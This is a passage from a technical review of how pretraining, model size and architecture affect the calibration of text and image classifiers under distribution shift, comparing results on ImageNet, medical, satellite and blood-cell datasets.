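| HC3 → ELI5 | 84.0% | 0.147 | 79.7% | 0.193 |
| ELI5 → HC3 | 85.5% | 0.139 | 90.5% | 0.093 |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on familiar texts, but under shift the better model depended on the training collection. When trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, RoBERTa still separated human from machine-written texts better than BERT did (an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.949), but it gave human texts an average probability of 41% of being machine-written. The shift harmed RoBERTa's calibration more than its discrimination, and it harmed calibration less in BERT, which had narrower pretraining.

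RoBERTa-large was also poorly calibrated on new data in *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026). It had an ECE of 10.2% on SNLI after fine-tuning on MNLI with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

Some encoders are badly calibrated even without a shift. Desai and Durrett's encoders had in-distribution ECEs below 3%, but Kim and colleagues measured 9.5% for RoBERTa on newsgroup messages. The amount of labelled data may partly explain the difference, since RoBERTa was fine-tuned on only about 9,100 messages, while SNLI has 549,000 training pairs. When Kim and colleagues cut the training data to a tenth, ECE rose from 9.5% to 11.4% for newsgroup messages, from 4.1% to 7.4% for film reviews and from 2.4% to 4.1% for question classification. Pretraining lets an encoder reach high accuracy with fewer labelled examples, but it does not ensure good calibration when those examples are few.

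## Image models: separating size from pretraining

Researchers have compared many more image models than text encoders, so they are better able to separate size, pretraining and architecture. Three large studies still disagree about what keeps a model calibrated. Minderer and colleagues point to architecture, Naganuma and colleagues to size and the amount of pretraining data, and Roschewitz and colleagues to pretraining but not size. Much of the disagreement comes from their designs:

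| | Minderer and colleagues | Naganuma and colleagues | Roschewitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 180, from 16 families | 100 pretrained models | 240 trained from scratch, 180 fine-tuned |
| Labelled task data | 1.3 million images | 10,000 to 590,000 images | 35,000 to 270,000 images |
| Pretraining compared | 1.3, 12.8 or 300 million images | Mostly 1.4 to 14 million images | None, or a large general collection |
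| Test of pretraining | ImageNet without shift | New styles, photo collections and hospitals | Original and shifted data |
| Temperature scaling | With and without | Without | With and without |

### More pretraining data, same calibration on ImageNet

A model family, in the study by Minderer and colleagues, is a group of models that share a design and training method but differ in size. The main families are:

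- ViT (Vision Transformer), with 87 to 633 million parameters, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with a transformer.
- MLP-Mixer, with 60 to 590 million parameters, which also works on patches but uses only simple fully connected layers.
- BiT, with 26 to 937 million parameters, a convolutional network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture.
- SimCLR, a convolutional network with nearly the same architecture as BiT, which learned from pictures without labels.
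- ResNeXt-WSL, a convolutional network that learned from the hashtags on social media pictures.

All of these models, whether or not they were pretrained, learned the ImageNet classes from ImageNet's labelled training images. Minderer and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000. Temperature scaling largely removes differences in average confidence, so the remaining ECE reflects errors that a single temperature cannot correct.

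To test the effect of pretraining, they compared BiT models that had learned from collections of three sizes before fine-tuning. These are the ECE values on ImageNet after temperature scaling:

| Model | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 26 million | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 388 million | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

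The 1.3 million images are ImageNet, so the models in that column were trained only on the task's images. Pretraining on 230 times as many images left the smaller model's ECE unchanged. The larger model's ECE varied more, without a consistent trend, and was higher than the smaller model's in every column. But accuracy improved with more data, especially in larger models.

Models usually train for longer on larger image collections, so Minderer and colleagues also varied collection size and training length separately. The number of images had no clear effect when the number of training steps was fixed. Longer pretraining cut the error of BiT-R101x3 from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

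The families differed more consistently. After temperature scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer had a lower ECE than BiT models of similar accuracy, and BiT had a lower ECE than SimCLR. Changing BiT's size or pretraining data did not close its gap to ViT. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were all pretrained on large labelled datasets, so Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture explains the difference between them, perhaps because ViT and MLP-Mixer do not use convolutions.

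This is an argument by elimination, and the families also differ in other details of training. BiT and SimCLR are versions of the same convolutional network, so the gap between them is hard to attribute to architecture. The gap suggests that the kind of pretraining can matter even where the amount does not.

### Larger models under corruption

Without a shift, larger models tended to have a slightly higher ECE than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the larger of two ViT models had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, as both its error and ECE fell with size. ECE differences this small can depend on how the analyst bins the predictions.

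As corruption in ImageNet-C became more severe, ECE rose more slowly in larger models. At high severity, the relationship between size and calibration reversed in most families, with larger models better calibrated. This reversal was clearest after temperature scaling. ECE also rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families.

Higher accuracy may explain the advantage of larger models. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error x for every model and test set, and found that in some families a simple curve fits well:

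$$\text{ECE} = a\,x^{k}$$

In such a family, you can predict a model's ECE on a dataset almost entirely from its error there, regardless of its size. A larger model would then be better calibrated on corrupted images because it makes fewer mistakes on them. But the constants a and k differ between families, so accuracy does not explain why ViT is better calibrated than BiT.

The ranking of the families was much the same on three test sets without computer-generated damage: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was usually true on these sets. Ovadia and colleagues had found less consistency under shift when they compared methods of training and recalibrating the same network. Differences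 between architectures, which Minderer and colleagues compared, seem to carry over better to new data.

### One hundred pretrained models on new domains

Naganuma and colleagues took 100 pretrained models with 3 to about 600 million parameters and fine-tuned each on new tasks. Four of their datasets come from DomainBed, a benchmark in which each dataset combines several sources or styles, called domains. They kept one domain from each of these datasets for testing and trained on the others. The test domains were art in PACS (seven classes) and OfficeHome (65 classes of everyday objects), clip art in DomainNet (345 classes), and the photo collection VOC2007 in VLCS (five classes). The fifth dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from five hospitals.

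ECE on the test domain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

$$\text{ECE} \approx a - b \log N$$

Each doubling of size lowered ECE by about the same amount, whether from 25 to 50 million parameters or from 250 to 500 million. ECE was also lower when the same architecture was pretrained on more images. Most models in this comparison were ViTs or ConvNeXts (a recent type of convolutional network), pretrained either on ImageNet's 1.4 million images or on versions of ImageNet with 12 to 14 million.

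Several models did not follow the trend:

- VGG, an older convolutional network, has 133 to 144 million parameters but was less accurate and worse calibrated than its size would suggest. Its accuracy on ImageNet is only 69% to 72%, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters.
- MLP-Mixer also did worse than its size would suggest. The version with 208 million parameters is less accurate on ImageNet than the one with 60 million (72% against 77%).
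- EfficientNet, whose developers used an automated search to maximise accuracy on ImageNet, was less accurate on the new domains than its ImageNet results would predict, and its calibration was also poor. Additional pretraining on 300 million unlabelled images did not reliably lower its ECE.
- CLIP, which Naganuma and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, had a higher ECE with a larger image encoder. They tried only three encoders, of 38 to 88 million parameters.

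The VGG and MLP-Mixer results suggest that more parameters improve calibration only if they make the model more accurate. Accuracy could also account for much of the overall trend. On the art images of OfficeHome, a ResNet-50 was 60% accurate and a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters was 77% accurate. If both had the same average confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 17 percentage points smaller for the ConvNeXt. Naganuma and colleagues propose that larger models generalise better partly because they are less overconfident, but it is at least as plausible that they are less overconfident because they make fewer mistakes.

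Some of the datasets also test the effects of shift better than others. On DomainNet, all seven models for which Naganuma and colleagues list accuracies were 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate on the unseen clip art than on held-out images from the training domains. The training domains include quick doodles and infographics, which are harder to classify. On Camelyon17, every model was over 90% accurate and had an ECE near zero, which left little room for size to help. The advantage of size was also less clear when the test domain was the product pictures of OfficeHome or the photographs of PACS, where most models were already accurate.

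### Pretrained models and models trained from scratch

Naganuma and colleagues compared only pretrained models, but Roschewitz and colleagues also included models trained from random initial weights. For each of eight tasks, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained image encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, pretrained on images with text, and DINOv2 and MAE, pretrained on images alone. For the medical tasks, they added BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on 15 million biomedical images with text. They trained each architecture and encoder with five loss functions, for a total of 420 models.

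All the shifts arise naturally:

| Task | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30, broad categories | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes |
| iWildCam, animals | Photographs from one set of wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places |
| DomainNet, objects | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
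| Chest X-rays, any disease | The CheXpert collection | The MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | The EyePACS collection | Two collections from other countries |
| Breast density | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners and a different image type |

The fine-tuned models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both the original and the shifted data. Under shift, they were still better calibrated when the models trained from scratch had been recalibrated with one of the most effective methods. The difference was clearer in the Brier score than in ECE, partly because the fine-tuned models were also more accurate.

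The pretrained encoders are larger than most of the networks trained from scratch, so Roschewitz and colleagues checked whether size explained the encoders' better calibration. Among the models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The researchers then compared two versions of ViT-Base, which has about 87 million parameters, one trained from scratch and the other starting from DINOv2's weights. The pretrained version was better calibrated, and size cannot explain that difference.

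This is the best-controlled test in the three studies of whether pretraining helps. The finding about size is weaker, because the six networks trained from scratch differ in architecture as well as size. The largest is a vision transformer, which usually needs a lot of training data, but for some tasks it had fewer than 40,000 images. Its poor calibration may therefore result more from training a transformer on too little data than from its size.

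### How far the results agree

Minderer and colleagues and Naganuma and colleagues seem to contradict each other on how the amount of pretraining data affects calibration. Both increased the data about tenfold, from ImageNet to a larger version of it. ECE stayed about the same or rose slightly in the first study and fell in the second. However, the first study measured ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling, and the second measured it on new domains without temperature scaling.

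An example shows why pretraining could matter in only one of these tests. Suppose more pretraining raises a model's accuracy on the original data from 76% to 84%. Temperature scaling on that data brings average confidence close to accuracy in both cases, so both confidence gaps are near zero and the extra pretraining appears to have no effect. On shifted data, nothing adjusts the confidence:

| Pretraining | Accuracy, original → shifted | Average confidence, original → shifted | Confidence gap, original → shifted |
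|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 76% → 50% | 76% → 62% | 0 → +12 points |
| More | 84% → 66% | 84% → 74% | 0 → +8 points |

More pretraining helps here because the model loses less accuracy, and the benefit appears only under shift. Minderer and colleagues varied BiT's pretraining data but reported its effect only on ImageNet, so their result does not rule out a benefit under shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues, however, found that pretraining improved calibration on the original data too, probably because their eight tasks have far less labelled data. The BiT models had 1.3 million labelled images for their task, enough to learn it well without any others. With far fewer images, a large network trained from scratch can easily overfit and become overconfident.

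The effect of model size may depend on pretraining, which would make the results on size more consistent. Guo et al. and Roschewitz et al. both found that larger networks trained from scratch were worse calibrated. In the other two studies, larger pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than smaller ones. Extra parameters seem to need enough data to improve accuracy, and Minderer et al. found that more pretraining data raised accuracy most in larger models.

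MLP-Mixer fits this explanation. Minderer and colleagues tested versions pretrained on at least 300 million images, and these were among the best calibrated models. The versions in the study by Naganuma and colleagues were pretrained on about 14 million images and were among the exceptions. Avoiding convolutions is therefore not enough to ensure good calibration. Su and colleagues' poor results with a vision transformer trained from scratch support this. Architecture may well matter, but apparently only with enough pretraining.

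It is unclear whether pretraining improves calibration beyond its effect on accuracy. To find out, one would vary the pretraining data of a single architecture, apply temperature scaling on the original data, and compare models that are equally accurate on the shifted data. None of the three studies did this. The closest evidence is Su and colleagues' test of a pretrained network with a new output layer. It suggested a benefit beyond accuracy, but covered only one architecture with fairly narrow pretraining.

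### When pretraining already covers the shifted data

A pretrained model may have been trained on images like those in a shifted test set. Drawings, for example, are new to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs but not to CLIP, which was trained on pictures collected across the web.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched for near-duplicates of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet classes, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated drawings and 35% of those with no similar picture in LAION-400M. The researchers then removed every image from LAION-400M that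 was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so near-duplicates were not the main reason for its success.

The remaining images still included millions of drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed a whole style instead of individual pictures. They trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images and measured its average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, such as drawings and clip art:

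| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost nearly half of its accuracy on them but almost none on photographs. The experiment did not measure calibration, but CLIP would have become more overconfident on renditions unless its confidence also fell by about 19 percentage points. Some of web-trained models' advantage on DomainNet's clip art and sketches may therefore come from training on many such pictures.

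Fine-tuning does not seem to remove this dependence. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) scored each DomainBed image by how well CLIP matched it to its class name before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect on high-scoring images and could be almost zero on low-scoring ones. A low score may also mean that the image is mislabelled or hard to classify, so the result does not prove that similar images were missing from pretraining.

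DINOv2 may have a similar advantage on Living17 and Entity30. Both tasks come from BREEDS, which builds its broad categories from ImageNet classes. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that the model's 142 million pretraining images came from ImageNet's training set, a larger version of ImageNet, several other collections, and web pictures that resemble them. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes this dataset as closely aligned with standard image benchmarks. DINOv2 has therefore probably seen many pictures of the subtypes that are new to a model trained from scratch, though without labels.

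Naganuma and colleagues tried to limit such overlap by leaving out models pretrained on LAION and reporting CLIP separately. This probably worked for drawings and clip art, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up about 1% of ImageNet's training set, compared with 8% to 14% of the web images. The approach worked less well for test domains that resemble ImageNet photographs.

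Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested how much a ResNet-50 relies on its ImageNet pretraining in DomainBed. They either fine-tuned the whole network or froze it and trained only the output layer. If the frozen network does as well or better, its success on the test domain must come mostly from pretraining. The table shows three of the domains that Naganuma and colleagues used for testing:

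| Test domain | Accuracy, frozen network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, art | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| OfficeHome, art | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| VLCS, VOC2007 photographs | 77.2% | 73.5% |

The frozen network did better on two of the three. Yu and colleagues also measured how much the images differ from ImageNet and found that OfficeHome's art was much closer to it than PACS's art. They conclude that pretraining leaks information about the test domains. But fine-tuning can also damage useful general features, which would produce the same pattern, so the test is only suggestive.

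Pretraining labels seem to be part of the leak. When Yu and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet images without labels, fine-tuning the whole network was better again. This may help explain why Naganuma and colleagues found that vision transformers pretrained with labels did better under shift than those pretrained without.

Overlap can also come from altering images during pretraining. Many general image models learn from images that have been randomly blurred or recoloured, and common tests of shift use similar corruptions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares general encoders with encoders pretrained on satellite images, which usually learn from cropped images without such changes. On corrupted satellite images, the specialised group was more overconfident than the general group for all three types of corruption at all five severities, and no more accurate. The two groups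 also differ in architecture and capacity, so the blurring and recolouring are only one possible explanation.

Pretraining still gives the benefit the benchmark shows when a user's data resemble the pretraining collection, but it may not when the data are unusual. The best evidence that pretraining can help even when its data overlap little with the task comes from the medical tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues, where the fine-tuned models were also better calibrated. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) argues that DINOv2 was trained on few or no medical images, because its developers searched for pictures similar to those in collections of everyday photographs. However, Roschewitz and colleagues' results are averages over five encoders, and one of them, BiomedCLIP, was trained on biomedical images.

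## Large image models that start underconfident, and specialised domains where the advantage shrinks

Most of the image models discussed so far become more overconfident when the images change. Some newer models start out underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies, and their ECE falls when the images get harder. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes this as improved calibration under shift. However, at least part of the improvement occurs because the shift pushes the models toward overconfidence, which offsets their initial underconfidence.

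### Three newer models and three older ones

Hekler and colleagues tested six publicly available models, all of which finished their training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Model | Group | Type | Pretraining before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | Transformer | None |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | Transformer | Larger version of ImageNet |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | Convolutional | Larger version of ImageNet |
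| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | Transformer | Larger version of ImageNet, filling in hidden parts of pictures |
| EVA-S/14 | Newer | Transformer | Larger version of ImageNet, filling in hidden parts of pictures |

They measured ECE on 90% of ImageNet's validation images and on 97 shifted datasets. Of these, 95 are corrupted copies of the validation images (19 types of corruption at five severities), and the other two are ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

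On ImageNet itself, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The reliability diagrams show that the newer models were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. The number of bins did not change this pattern.

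Under the shift to ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. On the corrupted images, the older models' ECE rose with each increase in severity, while the newer models' ECE fell even as they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-A, which is biased against ResNet-50, ECE rose sharply in the older models but hardly changed in the newer ones.

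### Two errors that cancel

An invented example shows how ECE can fall while a model gets worse. Two models are equally accurate, and a shift lowers their accuracy by 12 points and their confidence by 5. They differ only in how confident they were to begin with. If each model gives all its answers the same confidence, the results are:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence gap | ECE | Brier score of the chosen answer |
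|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts underconfident | 0.86 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.01 | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.127 → 0.193 |
| Starts overconfident | 0.86 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.84 | +0.03 → +0.10 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.121 → 0.202 |

Both models respond to the shift in exactly the same way, but ECE improves in one and more than triples in the other. The Brier score gets worse in both. In general,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{gap}_{\text{original}} + (\text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence})$$

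The term in brackets is 0.07 for both models. It measures how much more accuracy fell than confidence, and it does not depend on the model's initial calibration. For the first model, ECE is lower than before the shift as long as this term is between 0 and 0.16, twice the initial underconfidence. Under a stronger shift that lowered accuracy to 0.50 and confidence to 0.62, the gap would be +0.12, and the model would be worse calibrated than on the original data.

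### Robustness or an offset

The same reasoning applies to the measured results. If the newer models were underconfident at every confidence level on ImageNet, their confidence gap rose by at least 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2. If the older models were overconfident at every level on ImageNet-V2, their gap rose by at least 1.6 to 5.1 points. These ranges overlap, so on this mild shift the opposite trends in ECE mostly result from how the models were calibrated on ImageNet.

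There also seems to be a real difference under stronger shifts. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by less in the newer models than in the older ones. The newer models also kept a lower ECE after recalibration on ImageNet, which removes most of the initial underconfidence. Their accuracy also fell less, which could explain much of this remaining advantage. The initial underconfidence matters too, since recalibrating EVA on ImageNet made its ECE worse under heavy corruption.

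Starting underconfident is less useful than being robust because it helps only with shifts of a certain size. ConvNeXt was underconfident on all the data, even under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues suggest that this kind of caution may be welcome in medicine, but it can also create unnecessary work for doctors. Suppose a clinic sends a doctor every scan on which the model's confidence is below 0.8. If the model gives a confidence of 0.78 to answers that are right 86% of the time, the doctor would have to review all of those scans, even though they meet the clinic's standard.

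### Possible causes of the underconfidence

Comparing the six models does not establish that large-scale pretraining causes the underconfidence. ViT belongs to the older group, but its developers pretrained it on practically the same collection of about 14 million images as the three newer models. Architecture does not separate the groups either, because both contain convolutional networks and transformers. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and training methods as possible causes but do not determine which are responsible. Doing so would require training many large models that differ in one respect at a time.

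One plausible training method is label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and gives the remainder to all the classes. With smoothing strength λ and K classes, a model that has learned a true probability p gets the lowest expected loss by giving

$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

For λ = 0.1, K = 1,000 and p = 0.86, this is 0.774. Label smoothing at a commonly used strength could therefore make a model about as underconfident as ConvNeXt. This is only a check on the size of the effect, since real networks do not reach this ideal solution.

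Roschewitz and colleagues found experimental evidence that such training can produce the same pattern. They fine-tuned pretrained encoders with label smoothing and a second loss term that rewards less concentrated probabilities. Without recalibration, these models were better calibrated under shift on six of eight tasks than models trained with other losses, but they were often worse calibrated on the original data. Another candidate is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports that calibration after mixup depends strongly on the setting that controls the blending.

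CLIP can be underconfident for an unrelated reason. It scores each class by the similarity between a picture and the class name. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these raw scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. For example, if one of 1,000 classes has a similarity of 0.3 and the rest have 0.2, softmax gives the first a probability of only 0.0011. Multiplying the similarities by 100 raises it to 0.96, so this underconfidence comes entirely from the scale of the scores.

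### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then tested whether the newer models behave the same way on specialised images. They fine-tuned versions of ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT pretrained on ImageNet on four datasets: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays of children, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. The datasets contain 780 to 109,309 images and two to seven classes. In each case they first trained only a new output layer, then the whole network, with smaller changes to the early layers.

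The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they detect local patterns such as edges and textures, but they did not test this explanation. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for ViT on ImageNet, so a ranking of architectures based on everyday photographs may not hold in other domains.

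The evidence is weaker for the ultrasound dataset, which is the smallest. Its standard test split has 156 images, or about ten for each of 15 bins, so sampling bias inflates ECE, especially for the less accurate transformers.

Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 types of corruption to the skin photographs, including black corners and printed characters like those in real clinical images. This time ECE rose along with classification error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, while ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE overall. ConvNeXt was much better calibrated than ResNet, so some benefit of the newer design or its pretraining remained.

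They conclude that the unusual behavior on ImageNet came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from architecture. The same architectures behaved differently on skin images, which supports the claim about architecture. The claim about training is less certain, because fine-tuning may simply have removed the initial underconfidence, leaving nothing to offset the growing overconfidence.

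The skin-image results show only that a pretrained model whose ECE falls on shifted ImageNet data may not have the same drop in a new field. They do not test whether pretraining helps in medicine, because all four models were pretrained. Roschewitz and colleagues did find that pretraining helped on medical tasks.

### Satellite images

If pretraining works best when its images resemble those of the task, encoders pretrained on satellite images should have an advantage on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study that found them more overconfident than general encoders under corruption, tested this with eight satellite encoders, seven general ones and a baseline of random filters that had learned nothing. All 16 were frozen, and a simple linear classifier learned each task from their outputs. The table gives averages over four classification datasets at the middle level of severity:

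| Corruption | Accuracy, all 16 | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders | ECE, random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Clouds and shadows | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Without corruption, all the groups were almost equally well calibrated, including the random filters, though these were less accurate. Under clouds and noise, both kinds of pretraining gave far better calibration than none. Under blur, the satellite encoders were no better calibrated than the random filters at this severity, and they were worse at the next level (0.26 against 0.21).

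Several of the satellite encoders can use colour bands that ordinary cameras do not record, but these extra bands do not explain the difference between the groups. The difference was slightly larger on the two datasets where every encoder received the same ordinary colour images, with an ECE of 0.44 against 0.25 under clouds.

Initial confidence doesn't explain the difference between the groups either, although it matters for individual encoders. Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and Swin-Tiny, a general one, had almost the same ECE on clean images (0.062 and 0.064). Under clouds, Prithvi's rose to 0.59 and Swin-Tiny's only to 0.09. Temperature scaling on clean images lowered Prithvi's ECE under clouds but raised Swin-Tiny's, so Prithvi was probably overconfident initially and Swin-Tiny underconfident. But after the same scaling was applied to all encoders, the group averages under clouds still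 differed, at 0.40 and 0.25.

The satellite encoders were only slightly less accurate under corruption than the general ones, so accuracy is not a sufficient explanation. Their confidence must have fallen less. *Beyond Accuracy* links this to their features, the numbers that an encoder passes to the classifier. On a measure of how similarly the pictures were arranged in feature space before and after corruption, where 1 means no change, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the general ones 0.61. If the features hardly change, the classifier's confidence tends not to fall, even when the corruption has removed the information it needs. About 14% of the satellite encoders' predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from pictures whose features had moved more than the median, compared with 6% for the general encoders.

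This evidence is correlational and has a clear exception. Panopticon, a satellite encoder that accepts images from any type of sensor, had stable features but was the least overconfident by this last measure. Its varied pretraining data may have helped, but one encoder is too few to tell.

The closest comparison in the study is between two encoders pretrained with the same method, DINOv3, one on satellite images and the other on general ones. At middle severity, the satellite version had the higher ECE under clouds (0.33 against 0.26), noise (0.71 against 0.28) and blur (0.20 against 0.09), but at the highest cloud severity the two were about equal (0.50 and 0.52). The two encoders also differ in architecture, since the satellite version is a transformer and the general one is a ConvNeXt.

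### Blood cells and tissue from other scanners

Artificial corruption may not represent the changes between real laboratories. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 frozen encoders on pictures of white blood cells from four collections. Some encoders were trained on blood cells, some on tissue slides or other biomedical images, and others on general photographs. A linear classifier was trained to distinguish five cell types in one collection and then tested on the other three, which differ in microscope, scanner and preparation. One of the three includes smartphone pictures.

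Average ECE rose from 0.004 on the original collection to 0.35 on the others, and the Brier score rose from 0.013 to 0.78. Assigning a probability of 20% to each of the five cell types would score 0.80, so the classifiers' probabilities were on average hardly better than a uniform guess.

Sharma and Tapadiva do not compare ECE between types of pretraining, so their calibration results show only that frozen encoders as a group failed badly. Their accuracy results do allow a comparison. They use macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every cell type equal weight and penalises both missed cells and false alarms. The table gives the score on the original collection and on each of the new ones (Matek, MLL23 and Raabin):

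| Model | Pretraining images | Original | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells, mainly red | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DINOv2-B | General | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
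| ResNet-50 | General (ImageNet) | 0.980 | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.304 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

The four blood-cell encoders averaged 0.55 across the three new collections, compared with 0.46 for the eight general encoders and 0.41 for the three encoders for tissue or other biomedical images. The best general encoder, DINOv2-B, almost matched the best blood-cell encoder. ResNet-18, a small task model trained from scratch, scored higher than ten of the 15 encoders on Matek but lower than all of them on the other two collections.

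The advantage of the blood-cell encoders is hard to interpret because DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three of the new collections, and RedDino's also overlapped with public blood-cell data. To test how much such exposure could matter, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general encoder on labelled Matek images and then trained a new classifier on the original collection. The score rose by 0.28 on Matek and by 0.15 on MLL23, which the encoder had not been trained on, so part of the Matek gain was specific to that laboratory. Fine-tuning with labels is a stronger intervention than pretraining without them, so the effect on DinoBloom may be smaller.

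In this study, a simple classifier could use the features to identify which collection a picture came from with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 89% for the type of cell. The features therefore changed a great deal between laboratories, yet confidence stayed far too high. Stable features may contribute to overconfidence on corrupted satellite images, but overconfidence can also occur without them.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 384 breast tumour slides on five devices. They used 14 frozen encoders to predict tumour grade and three routine markers, with classifiers trained on slides from other hospitals. The models' ability to rank patients hardly changed from one scanner to another, but their predicted probabilities shifted. A threshold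 chosen for one scanner could therefore lead to a different decision when the same slide is scanned on another.

Neither more pretraining data nor a larger or newer model reliably made the encoders more robust to the change of scanner. Thiringer and colleagues found that the two encoders trained on images with text, which they regard as having the most diverse data, seemed to have an advantage. One of these was trained on about 1.2 million image-caption pairs, many from medical publications, whereas the largest collection in the study contained 3.1 million whole slides from a private source. However, these two encoders were not among the most accurate, and they differed from the others in training method as well as data.

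### What kind of pretraining data seems to matter

The satellite results are fairly strong evidence that pretraining on the right subject does not ensure good calibration under shift. Neither initial confidence nor accuracy explains the satellite encoders' higher ECE. But the results come from one study of frozen encoders with artificial corruption, and fine-tuning might change them.

Pretraining may improve calibration under shift if its data vary in the same ways as the data the model will be used on. This explanation is uncertain, but it fits most of the evidence. General encoders often learn from blurred and recoloured pictures, and images from publications come from many laboratories and devices. Su and colleagues found a similar effect with labelled data, where including more subtypes per category improved calibration on unseen subtypes. However, none of these studies varied only the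 diversity of the pretraining images and measured the effect on calibration. A direct test would pretrain one architecture with one method on satellite images, with and without blurring and recolouring, and again on general photographs.

ECE on clean data is a poor guide for choosing an encoder. In the satellite study, the ranking of the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (rank correlation 0.07). A small labelled sample from the new sensor, scanner or laboratory would be a better guide than the clean results or the subject of the pretraining images.

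## Language models that generate answers

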